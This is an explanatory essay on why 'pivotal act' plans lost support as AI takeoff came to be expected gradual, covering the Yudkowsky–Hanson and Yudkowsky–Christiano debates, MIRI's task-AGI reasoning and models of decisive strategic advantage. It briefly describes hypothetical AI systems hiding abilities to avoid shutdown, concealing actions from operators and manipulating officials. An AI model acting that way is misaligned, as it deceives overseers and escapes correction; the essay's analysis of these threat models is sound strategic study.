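# Why pivotal acts lost support as AI takeoff came to be expected to be gradual

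## What are a pivotal act and a gradual takeoff?

A pivotal act is a single large intervention that makes humanity's long-run future much safer, typically by stopping anyone from building an AI that would destroy the world. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In the usual version, one project builds the first advanced AI that reliably does what its makers intend, then uses that AI to carry out the act. The idea suited a forecast in which one project would quickly pull far ahead of the rest. It lost support as more strategists came to expect AI's abilities to rise gradually, with several projects close together.

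The AI in question is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking, defines AI alignment as the problem of "creating artificially intelligent computer systems such that running them is a good idea". An aligned AGI pursues what its operators want from it. If an unaligned AGI is capable enough, nobody can stop it from pursuing something else.

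Even if one careful project solves alignment for its own system, other groups can still build theirs badly, and on Yudkowsky's view a single bad one is enough to end the world. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could destroy the world soon after learning to build AGI. In a fundraising document, MIRI (2017) sketched a plan to end this period with a deliberately limited AGI. It argued that ending the period has to come first, because humanity needs a long stretch of stability to work out what kind of future it wants, and irreversible choices about that made under time pressure will probably be disastrous.

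### A guarded term

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The billion-year timescale is meant to exclude most good actions, leaving the very few that change how the future is decided or, in Yudkowsky's image, upset the gameboard.

He illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a fatal one. Someone keeps dealing until they turn up an ace or another card that stops the deal. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the dealing would continue. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal, and a card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal either.

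Two of Arbital's examples qualify as pivotal acts. One is a Task AGI, a powerful AI built to carry out limited, specified tasks, that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising anywhere, even if only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. The other is an AI that scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. This qualifies even though the copies might fail to solve alignment, because they could do a century of thinking in under four days.

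Arbital does not count curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as pivotal acts, because neither would resolve the alignment problem. It treats a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

Yudkowsky made "pivotal act" a guarded term because he expected people to stretch its meaning. *Guarded definition*, a companion page, explains the convention. Someone in a discussion who expects pressure to broaden a concept reserves a term for the narrow meaning and asks others not to broaden it. Stretching the term after that counts as unusually discourteous.

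The pressure he had in mind was partly financial. For example, a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety", but a researcher would rather write about driverless lorries and unemployment because they know they can finish that paper. They therefore argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but according to Arbital, the paper adds a little to a large pool with many other inputs, so its effect on the final outcome is tiny. The fifty fast researchers, by contrast, would be the only ones of their kind.

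The same standard rules out some ideas from inside the field. An AI that can only output machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance might be quite safe, but nobody has found a way to save the world with it. Complete safety is easy to get if usefulness doesn't matter (Yudkowsky's example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it). Anyone designing a limited AI therefore has to work out which pivotal act needs the least dangerous system.

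The page's present wording dates from November 2021. Before then, the page called any event that settled the world's fate "pivotal", whether good or bad, so it listed an unaligned AI's conquest of the universe alongside a dramatic enhancement of human intelligence. This made it unclear what people were asking when they asked how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. Yudkowsky agreed to an edit that kept "pivotal act" for the good events and used "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones, with "astronomically significant event" covering both. Texts from before the change may use "pivotal" in the wider sense.

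Many people still came to use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades, according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a forum post on the drift. The term went up on Arbital in 2015, but the post's author began to hear it only in 2020, and most people then picked it up from context without reading the definition. A delay can meet the definition only when combined with something that turns the time gained into a lasting good outcome. For example, if a second plan is sure to succeed provided humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then six years of delay is enough. One commenter wanted to drop the term because it draws a sharp line through a continuous range of actions and tempts people to look for heroic ones. Another answered that many vaguely helpful plans, even combined, may never get humanity out of the acute risk period. That reply seems right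 about what the concept is for, though it doesn't show that getting out requires one dramatic event.

The definition doesn't specify who performs the act or what gives them the right to do so. A single laboratory is the usual candidate because of a forecast about how AI would develop, and explaining that forecast requires some additional terms.

### Takeoff and the doubling test

Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI far beyond human ability. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and notes that writers are generally vague about when this has happened. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or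 centuries.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a different test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote the test in full in a transcribed debate about the essay. By this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year doubling has to finish first because any year in which output doubles also lies inside some four-year stretch in which it doubles, so every takeoff would otherwise count as slow.

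*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates that world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano claims that the world economy will spend years growing at something like 19% a year before it reaches 100%. He reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal.

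A takeoff can pass this test and still be alarmingly quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* contains a simple model in which AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Let AI output triple every year, and hold human output fixed at 1:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
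| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Total output first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5. Over the four years before that it very nearly doubles, and a little ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. Tripling is therefore roughly the dividing line between a slow takeoff, in which AI output grows more slowly than that, and a fast one. Yet in this borderline case, economic growth rises in three years from 7%, which is high but not unheard of for a single country, to 100%.

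Yudkowsky rejects both the forecast of a gradual takeoff and the use of world output to measure it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he expects output to grow at about 5% a year, without a period of spectacular growth, until an AI abruptly kills everyone. Regulation can keep useful AI out of the economy for years, and a sufficiently capable AI that wanted to avoid being switched off would hide its abilities, but neither would necessarily prevent an AI from killing everyone. If Yudkowsky is right, economic growth could stay steady even while the underlying technology advanced step by step. World output has not yet doubled within four years, so this measure cannot yet settle the disagreement.

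### Speed, abruptness and the number of projects

The term "slow takeoff" makes it easy to conflate several things that can vary separately. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes them. Speed is how quickly capabilities rise. Continuity is how smoothly they rise, or how far each step could have been predicted from the ones before. Polarity is how widely actors share the resulting power, from one dominant actor in a unipolar takeoff to several of comparable power in a multipolar one.

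Fast progress can be smooth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one beside it. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. People had been calling forecasts like his "slow", but he predicted only about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year.

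In a gradual takeoff, somewhat weaker AI already changes the world before the strongest AI arrives, whereas in a fast takeoff the world looks much as usual until shortly before vastly superhuman AI exists. On Christiano's picture, weaker AI has large effects sooner in a gradual takeoff. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a smooth takeoff may even reach superintelligence earlier than an abrupt one. "Gradual" is therefore a better word for it than "slow".

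How smooth a takeoff looks also depends on what one measures. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the rate of improvement is the same. Yudkowsky makes the same point with chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies work directly on making their systems useful and so are less likely to leave a huge gain just out of reach. The analogy seems weaker after that reply, but Yudkowsky's narrower claim that steady technical progress does not guarantee steady effects still holds.

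The number of projects near the front matters most directly for a pivotal act. A project's lead is how far ahead of its nearest rival it is, measured in time. A six-month lead could be decisive if capabilities leap in a week, but might matter little if they climb over a decade. This is why, as CeSIA suggests, a fast takeoff tends to produce one dominant actor, while a slower one tends to produce several. But one firm or government could still gather most of the world's computing power during a gradual takeoff and use better AI to extend its advantage.

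In the extreme case, one actor has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to achieve complete world domination if it chose to. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on the opposition, since a technology that would have let an actor conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that dominating the world can be much harder than destroying it. Several actors might each be able to destroy the world while none could control it, and a pivotal act would then be badly wanted but very hard to perform.

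Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that a fast takeoff gives little warning, but whoever has the first AI controls the whole process. In a gradual takeoff, he writes, people see the change coming, can test AIs weaker than the dangerous kind, and have time to involve governments. The outcome then depends on competition among states and large companies, and no single actor can control it.

If takeoff is gradual, there are two arguments against relying on a pivotal act. The capacity argument is that no project will be far enough ahead to stop all the others, because rivals will stay close and the world will already have armed itself with somewhat weaker AI. The need argument is that nobody will have to stop all the others at once, because warnings, experiments and ordinary institutions will have time to work. Either argument could be true without the other. If only the capacity argument holds,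 the world needs an act that no single project can perform.

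## Why did strategists plan around the first aligned system?

The capacity and need arguments are both objections to a plan that made good sense given its assumptions. The oldest assumption was that a single AI project might overtake the rest of the world in weeks. Yudkowsky defended it at length in 2008 against Robin Hanson, an economist who had shared the blog Overcoming Bias with him.

### A sudden and local takeoff

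Yudkowsky called the event he expected "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later essay, quotes him defining it as a fast, local increase in capability that takes weeks or hours and leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around. Such an AI could soon deliver technology that would take humans decades to develop. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, Hanson expected something closer to the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades and building on each other's inventions.

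Yudkowsky's argument depends on the difference between what makes improvements and what gets improved. Natural selection produces better animals, he wrote in June 2008, but with rare exceptions such as sexual reproduction, the animals don't change how natural selection works. Human brains produce better tools, and writing and science help people think, but neither comes close to redesigning the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be different, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next. It would need a certain level of ability before this process could sustain itself, and below that level it would get nowhere, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

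One objection is that each further gain in intelligence might take exponentially more effort. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection acted on humanity's ancestors with roughly constant force and doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence.

Hanson read this as a theory about history and tried to test it. If changes to the improver matter most, growth should have sped up most when such changes happened. He checked a list of five dramatic events in the fossil record and found that perhaps two fitted. The more recent arrivals of humans, farming and industry each raised growth rates by a similar factor, but Yudkowsky's ranking implies that the arrival of humans should have raised them by far the most. Hanson added that an AI able to change itself might not know how to do so usefully. Yudkowsky replied that population and output are poor measures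 of progress in design. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy a day can replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves. This is a fair point, but it leaves very little historical data that could count against his theory.

The exact speed of takeoff mattered less to Yudkowsky than whether it would be local. In his 2008 list of positions, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. But a slower takeoff means a small project has to keep its secret for longer. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. Another reader asked what the project would do if an insider threatened to go public unless the others changed the AI's goals.

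Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led by 33 to 32 afterwards, according to Hanson's account, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011). Hanson made little of the result because, he said, contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. He argued that one team could go from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks only if it found a single, enormously powerful innovation in AI architecture, which he thought quite unlikely.

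One commenter thought a local takeover could follow even from gradual and public progress. If the best public systems had reached the level of a chimpanzee, and the remaining step to human level was small, one group might take that step in secret. This argument has some force because it needs only one large jump, at the end. But that last step must also be cheap. A reader commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* identifies the importance of computing power as what Yudkowsky's models did not predict. Even if a small team has a good idea in private, it can't easily afford or hide a vast quantity of hardware.

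Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) generalized the reasoning about first movers. If a takeoff lasts days, the leading project will probably finish before its nearest rival has begun, so even a small lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage. A project with a six-month lead could spend five months checking its system for safety and still finish first if takeoff takes a week. If takeoff takes three years, the rival will be well into its own takeoff before the leader finishes, even if the leader never pauses.

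Bostrom also thought that "we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. If the first superintelligence determines the future, the most important question is whether its makers can control it. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) describes Bostrom's picture as a race between Dr. Good, who understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and Dr. Amoral. Alexander was much less worried about a Dr. Evil. He joked that if a villain managed to use the first superintelligence for his own ends, people should weep with joy, since any usable control over it is more than humanity has a right to expect. People who reasoned this way had a much stronger motive to help a careful project win than to ask who had authorised it.

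### From a sovereign AI to a task AGI

MIRI originally aimed to build a sovereign AI, which would steer the long-run future itself rather than perform one limited act. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described the goal he wanted to give this AI. As he explained again in *What I Think, If Not Why*, it would work out what the values of the whole human species would become after full reflection, and act on whatever had the most coherent support among them, rather than on its programmers' own values.

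Hanson replied that many people would regard building such an AI as "an act of war" on them, however fair the method. Yudkowsky thought this unfair, because someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes the whole pie. But Hanson objected to one group doing the dividing, even if the shares were fair. The legitimacy objection is therefore at least as old as the debate about takeoff.

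MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, originally expected to build the first aligned system itself. In a video online since 2011, Yudkowsky explained, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A commenter transcribed the quote under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), a forum post in which Wei Dai, one of the plan's earliest critics, reopened the argument with several people who had been close to MIRI.

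By the end of 2017 MIRI was describing a more modest first system, a task AGI. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists task-directed AGI and methods for limiting the scope of an AGI's work among the topics MIRI planned to write about. MIRI's December 2017 fundraising document puts task AGI at the centre of its account of how things could go well. These documents show that the change was public by then, but not when it began.

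Participants' recollections go back a little further. One commenter in Dai's thread remembers an intentional switch "around 2016", but isn't confident of the date. Another asked an AI search tool, which gave 2014 or 2015, partly because Yudkowsky's Arbital page on task-directed AGI dates from June 2015. This evidence can only place the switch roughly in the mid-2010s. Dai suspects that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the keenest to help build something himself.

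People in the thread also disagree about whether MIRI still meant to act on its own. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalls internal discussions of possible pivotal acts. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told the act had to be much bigger. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was in regular contact with MIRI's researchers for about a decade. He remembers the plan as making technical progress on alignment, building up a field that could contribute, and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. He sees an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds AGI on what to do with it. Taylor agrees that MIRI's own role was unclear, and the question is hard to settle because several years of research were confidential.

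MIRI does not seem to have explained publicly why it changed its aim, and a commenter complained about this under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a post by MIRI's Rob Bensinger. The 2017 document suggests a reason when it warns against settling the long-run future under time pressure, since a task AGI puts off that decision. But a task AGI also gives its human operators enormous power for as long as they use it. An Arbital passage that Taylor quotes in the same thread calls this a moral hazard, and notes that the makers of a sovereign AI face temptation mainly during development.

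### MIRI's chain of reasoning

MIRI arrived at the task AGI by working backwards. It began with a good outcome, asked for the likeliest way that outcome could come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do today. The chain has eight numbered steps:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about.
2. To do that without rushing, it needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and better judgement, and perhaps to solve alignment for fully autonomous AGI.
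3. Before a stable period can start, someone has to end the acute risk period.
4. Ending it takes some technology that reduces the risk. MIRI thought there were several plausible candidates.
5. The likeliest way to get such a technology soon enough is to have task AGIs develop it, by automating a fairly small set of concrete jobs in science and engineering.
6. That requires a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities needed for those jobs.
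7. Two things would make such a system possible. One (7a) is a technological edge held by a "strategically adequate" project. The other (7b) is a thorough understanding, within that project, of how its system solves problems.
8. To have that understanding, leading researchers must steer early on towards kinds of AGI that are easy to understand and align.

Bensinger clarified that this was what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well, not its organisational plan. MIRI's own research was aimed at step 8. MIRI also accepted that less likely paths to a good outcome deserved some of the world's effort, so "requires" in the chain means something weaker than strict necessity. This kind of argument can identify the best available route even if that route is poor, and changing a single estimate can change the conclusion.

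The word "minimal" also misled some readers into thinking that MIRI was recommending a minimally aligned AGI, or a weak system as a substitute for careful safety work. Bensinger explained that developers should do everything they can to make the system safe and also give it as few capabilities as the job allows. Each added capability makes alignment harder and creates more places for something to go wrong. If, for illustration, each capability carried an independent 5% chance of a fatal mistake, a system with 10 capabilities would avoid one about 60% of the time, and a system with 30 only about 21% of the time.

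A reader asked Bensinger whether developers could leave a known flaw unfixed and keep the system too small for the flaw to matter. He replied that a project relying heavily on this for its first AGI would probably be in a really bad state. He said a good design should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than intended. He preferred a system that never searches for solutions to problems its makers don't want solved over one that searches but fails for lack of hardware.

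In step 7b, MIRI similarly wanted developers to be able to say what all the AGI-grade computation in their system was for, much as security engineers can explain why a well-built program has no unforeseen weaknesses.

Only step 7a requires a lead, which must be large enough for the project to spend substantial time on safety. An adequate project would also have strong security, keep its research private, put alignment first, have enough resources and be committed to the common good. It would need what MIRI called "trustworthy command", meaning that everyone in charge understands the danger and that non-technical managers will not object if the technical leaders have to delete the code or abandon the project. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

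Some other steps also depend on being far ahead, although MIRI doesn't say so in the chain. Step 3 fails if a rival finishes a dangerous AGI before the act is complete. Step 5 relies on AGI arriving before any other technology that could end the acute risk period, which is less certain if somewhat weaker AIs have already spent years speeding up research in many places. Step 6 is the most demanding, because a system with deliberately few capabilities must still outmatch everything its rivals have. Taylor recalls that people at MIRI expected a large "capability overhang", a reserve of ability that competitors had not yet tapped. A limited AGI could then be far less efficient than it might have been and still not need to compete with anyone. If rivals are close behind, they may soon have the capabilities that the careful project leaves out.

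The remaining steps don't need a lead. A stable period would be just as valuable if several governments created it, and a well-understood design is useful to whoever has it. Step 8 even reduces the lead needed. MIRI expected that most kinds of AGI could be aligned after the fact only with delays of several years, so a project that started from an easier design would face a shorter delay.

### Could a small team know that its system was safe?

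Dai doubts that a careful project could ever be confident enough to use its lead, even if it got one. He began arguing against MIRI's plan in 2004, when he urged the institute to put more resources into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and to explore other routes, such as enhancing human intelligence. He explains the problem of hidden flaws in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, though he says the general idea was available much earlier.

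Dai calls some safety problems illegible, meaning that they are obscure or fall in a common blind spot, so people can overlook them and launch. A small team would have to find all the relevant ones in time. Even if alignment were easy, the team could not be justifiably sure of that. A cautious team would therefore never launch, which would make the plan pointless, and launching anyway would be reckless.

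Dai compares the situation to cryptography, where some encryption methods with published security proofs turned out years later to be insecure because an assumption in the proof was wrong, even though the whole field had every incentive to find mistakes. A small team working fast and in secret would have a harder problem and far less outside scrutiny. In a comment on *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, Dai notes that MIRI's team might have included only one philosopher. This matters because he considers philosophical errors, such as mistakes about what values are, among the most likely hidden flaws.

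Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the plan, describing his defence as 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. He argued that any other group that builds superintelligence, including a large international project, will have the same problems. Byrnes understood the plan's original selling point to be that it was very bad but every alternative was worse, so a list of its faults could not refute it. He was also sceptical of Dai's preferred alternative, because more geniuses would speed up the development of dangerous AI along with alignment work, and humanity might reach the same situation sooner.

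Carl Shulman, another researcher, had given a different answer about 14 years earlier. He thought a main purpose of a small team was to be able to abandon a line of research it couldn't show to be safe. Habryka believes MIRI's history supports this, because MIRI eventually gave up on its confidential research and changed course. That is some evidence that a small team can stop, but it doesn't tell us much about the harder case Dai has in mind, in which a team wrongly believes it has succeeded.

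A commenter who entered the field around 2011 thought Dai was asking for too much certainty. The commenter argued that experts can build systems that are probably quite secure, and that using a safe task AGI might be right if it somehow stood up to comprehensive scrutiny. Dai answered that speed and secrecy rule out such scrutiny. He also doubted that there was a good task to give the AI. If the AI merely disabled everyone's AI hardware, for example, people would start building replacements the next day.

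Byrnes is right that a plan has to be compared with its alternatives, but his comparison depends on his view that superintelligence takes ideas more than computing power, so somebody will eventually build it whatever anyone does. If so, a small, secretive team loses little by hurrying. But if dangerous AI needs enormous computing facilities and arrives after years of visibly improving systems, many outsiders can study the weaker versions and governments can regulate the facilities. Dai's objection is then much harder to answer, because the team would be giving up outside scrutiny to win a race that might be unnecessary.

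### What the plan assumed

Hanson doubted FOOM but agreed that a great deal depended on whether it would happen. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he wrote that if a local explosion might happen soon, it could make more sense for people not directly involved in building AI to worry now about how to control it. The premises below depend on takeoff speed to different degrees, and a strategist who comes to expect a gradual takeoff has no reason to drop all of them.

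| Premise | Does it depend on takeoff speed? |
|---|---|
| One project will reach AGI with a lead big enough to matter | Yes. The shorter the takeoff, the smaller the lead it needs. |
| That project can spend time on safety and still act first | Yes. In a long takeoff, rivals catch up or start their own climb meanwhile. |
| A deliberately limited AGI will outmatch everyone else's technology | Yes. Rivals with slightly weaker AI may be able to match it. |
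| AGI will come before any other technology that could end the acute risk period | Yes. Weaker AI may help to produce such technology earlier. |
| Nobody else will end the acute risk period in time | Partly. A gradual takeoff gives institutions more warning, but they may not use it. |
| The project can find the fatal flaws in its own system | Partly. Weaker systems allow more experiments, but some flaws may appear only in stronger ones. |
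| One badly built AGI could destroy the world | Partly. Defences built with weaker AI might contain it, or might not. |
| Each added capability makes an AGI harder to align | No. |
| Irreversible choices made in a hurry are likely to go badly | No. |
| The people in charge will use their power only for the agreed task | No. |
| One group may act for everyone without asking | No. |

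## Does a gradual takeoff leave any project able to act alone?

The capacity argument rests largely on Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly powerful one.

### The slightly worse AI

In a passage that he and Yudkowsky discuss, Christiano wrote that the slightly worse AI would bring economic growth and also "military capabilities (almost) as great". The military capabilities are what matter for a pivotal act. If last year's AI is nearly as good as this year's, a rival who is a year behind has something nearly as good as the leader's. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a set of notes on the debate, concludes that the runners-up can fight back fairly effectively.

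Christiano expects this because AI is a crowded field. When only a few people work on a technology, one of them may stumble on a huge improvement, but when many people do, they find the easy improvements quickly and progress becomes smoother. He thinks new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones, and that in an important field people notice them and invest heavily before they overtake the old ones. Rivals therefore get some warning of a new approach and a chance to copy it.

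Even Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30% in 2021, using his own doubling test. He gave 10–20% to the more extreme kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky expects. He therefore thought there was a substantial chance of the kind of world that pivotal acts were designed for.

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He thought a precursor with 95% of the technology might not have even 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, its pile of uranium and graphite was almost critical but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% slower than the Flyer. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

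He gave several reasons to expect similar thresholds in AI. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught, while one that could hide everything might act. Operators whose system can do impressive things but can't yet save the world would also keep quiet and wait, because showing it off would attract unwelcome attention. And an AI that can improve itself might go through many generations inside one company before anyone outside sees the first.

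Christiano answered the last point as before, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up research by then.

Yudkowsky's examples show that Christiano's principle has exceptions, but not how common they are. People remember Bitcoin and the Wright brothers because they were unusual, and Christiano thinks such jumps account for a very small share of technological progress. Even if they are rare, though, a single jump might be enough for a project to carry out a pivotal act.

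A threshold also gives the leader only a limited advantage. Even if AI becomes enormously more useful at a certain level, a rival three months behind will reach that level three months after the leader, unless the leader has stopped it by then. Yudkowsky's comparison between chimpanzees and humans has the same implication. The two diverged about seven million years ago, and Scott Alexander calculates in Astral Codex Ten that this is the same proportion of 500 million years of animal evolution as one year is of the history of AI research. He rightly calls the comparison forced. But if the jump did take a year, a project with a lead of a few months would still be partway through it when its rivals began.

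### What is a lead worth?

A simple formula shows how the value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. Let D be the number of months it takes for AI capability to double, and let L be the leader's lead in months. If the leader and its rival are on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). For a lead of three months, this gives:

| Capability doubles every | Doublings during the lead | Leader's advantage |
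|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.25 | 1.19 times |
| 3 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 times |
| 1 week | 13 | 8,192 times |

A three-month lead is an advantage of 19% in the first row and a factor of more than eight thousand in the last. This is why people who disagree about takeoff speed can look at the same two companies and disagree about whether one could ever dominate the other.

The formula leaves out many factors, including the ways rivals can catch up without repeating the leader's work from scratch. They can hire its staff, study its products or steal its code. If capability doubles every month and a leak cuts the lead from three months to six weeks, the leader's advantage falls from 8 times to 2.8 times.

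The leader also has to stop all of its rivals, who may work together. If capabilities doubled every month and simply added up, eight rivals each three months behind would together match the leader. Capabilities may not add up like this, since no number of chimpanzees could build a nuclear reactor. But they probably do for some purposes, such as running experiments, looking for weaknesses in software or producing equipment.

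Finally, it takes time to turn capability into power over the physical world. If an act takes six months to carry out and the lead is three months, then for the last three months rivals will have AI at least as good as the leader's was at the start. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. He was explaining why weaker AI might have little effect on the economy, but a project attempting a pivotal act would face the same delays.

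He thinks a sufficiently advanced AI could get around them, for example by manipulating officials. But he advises against building that skill into a system meant to stay under human control, because he considers human manipulation the most dangerous domain. A careful project might therefore have to accept delays that a reckless one could avoid.

### Does a lead survive when everything speeds up?

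In the table, the lead stays at three months however fast progress becomes. The most detailed attempt to show that one project could dominate even in a gradual takeoff turned out to depend mainly on whether this is realistic.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) started from Christiano's remark that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He argued that even then there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to take over the world if it chose to. He imagined that a well-meaning project would instead use its advantage to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects, which is close to a textbook pivotal act.

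He began with military history, claiming that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough to defeat the rest of the world in the industrial era, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, then a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that size.

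The usual objection is that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project chooses whether to publish its discoveries or hoard them. The leader can use its own secret discoveries as well as everything that is published, so it can have the most advanced technology while producing only a small part of the world's new ideas.

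This works only if the leader can keep its secrets and pay its bills. He thought it could do both for a few years. AI might make research 10 to 100 times faster, but spies and disloyal employees would still be human, so they wouldn't speed up nearly as much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept covering the losses.

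In the scenario he sketched, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. One of them has a year's lead, but leaks and sales reduce it to six months. He assumed progress at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, so six months would correspond to 5 to 50 years of industrial progress. The lead would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, which is towards the fast end of his range.

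Christiano objected that a company that hoards its technology gives up income it could spend on more research and computers. During an economic boom, investors rich enough to support it one year might be poor compared with its competitors' customers a few years later. If computing power matters most, a project with more of it than all its rivals combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and he thought it would then be more like a coalition of states than a company. Wei Dai suggested that a project could partly avoid the loss of income by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This seems right, and the project would then give up much less income than Kokotajlo had assumed. But its customers, including those building AI themselves, would also get some of the benefit.

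Another reply was that the 30-year figure comes from comparing great powers, which already made up a large part of the world. A project spending a billion dollars a year in 2019 accounted for roughly one part in 100,000 of the world economy. It would have to double in size about 17 times to be as big as the rest of the world, and most of those doublings would come before it was as large as a great power. Kokotajlo answered that the Spanish conquerors of Mexico had started with a similarly tiny share of the region's resources. That example shows that a small group can sometimes take over a much larger society, but not how often.

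The most damaging criticism came from Kokotajlo himself, who by early 2021 had withdrawn his central argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 300 ideas nobody else has, and its rivals get 100 new ideas a year, they will need three years to catch up. If general progress then becomes ten times faster, the rivals will get 1,000 ideas a year and could close the same gap in less than four months.

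He explained the mistake using the example of two cars on a motorway slip road. If both accelerate in the same way and one starts three seconds ahead, the distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first. This is what happens if every project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If instead 90% of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, representing public knowledge, the wind pushes the second car as hard as the first, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

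The correction also changes the values that belong in the formula. If progress is mostly shared, L falls when D falls. Suppose the doubling time drops from 12 months to one month and the lead drops from three months to about a week. L/D is still a quarter, and the leader is still only 19% ahead, even though progress is twelve times faster. The leader has the eightfold advantage in the table only if it keeps its full three-month lead, which requires it to make most of its progress privately.

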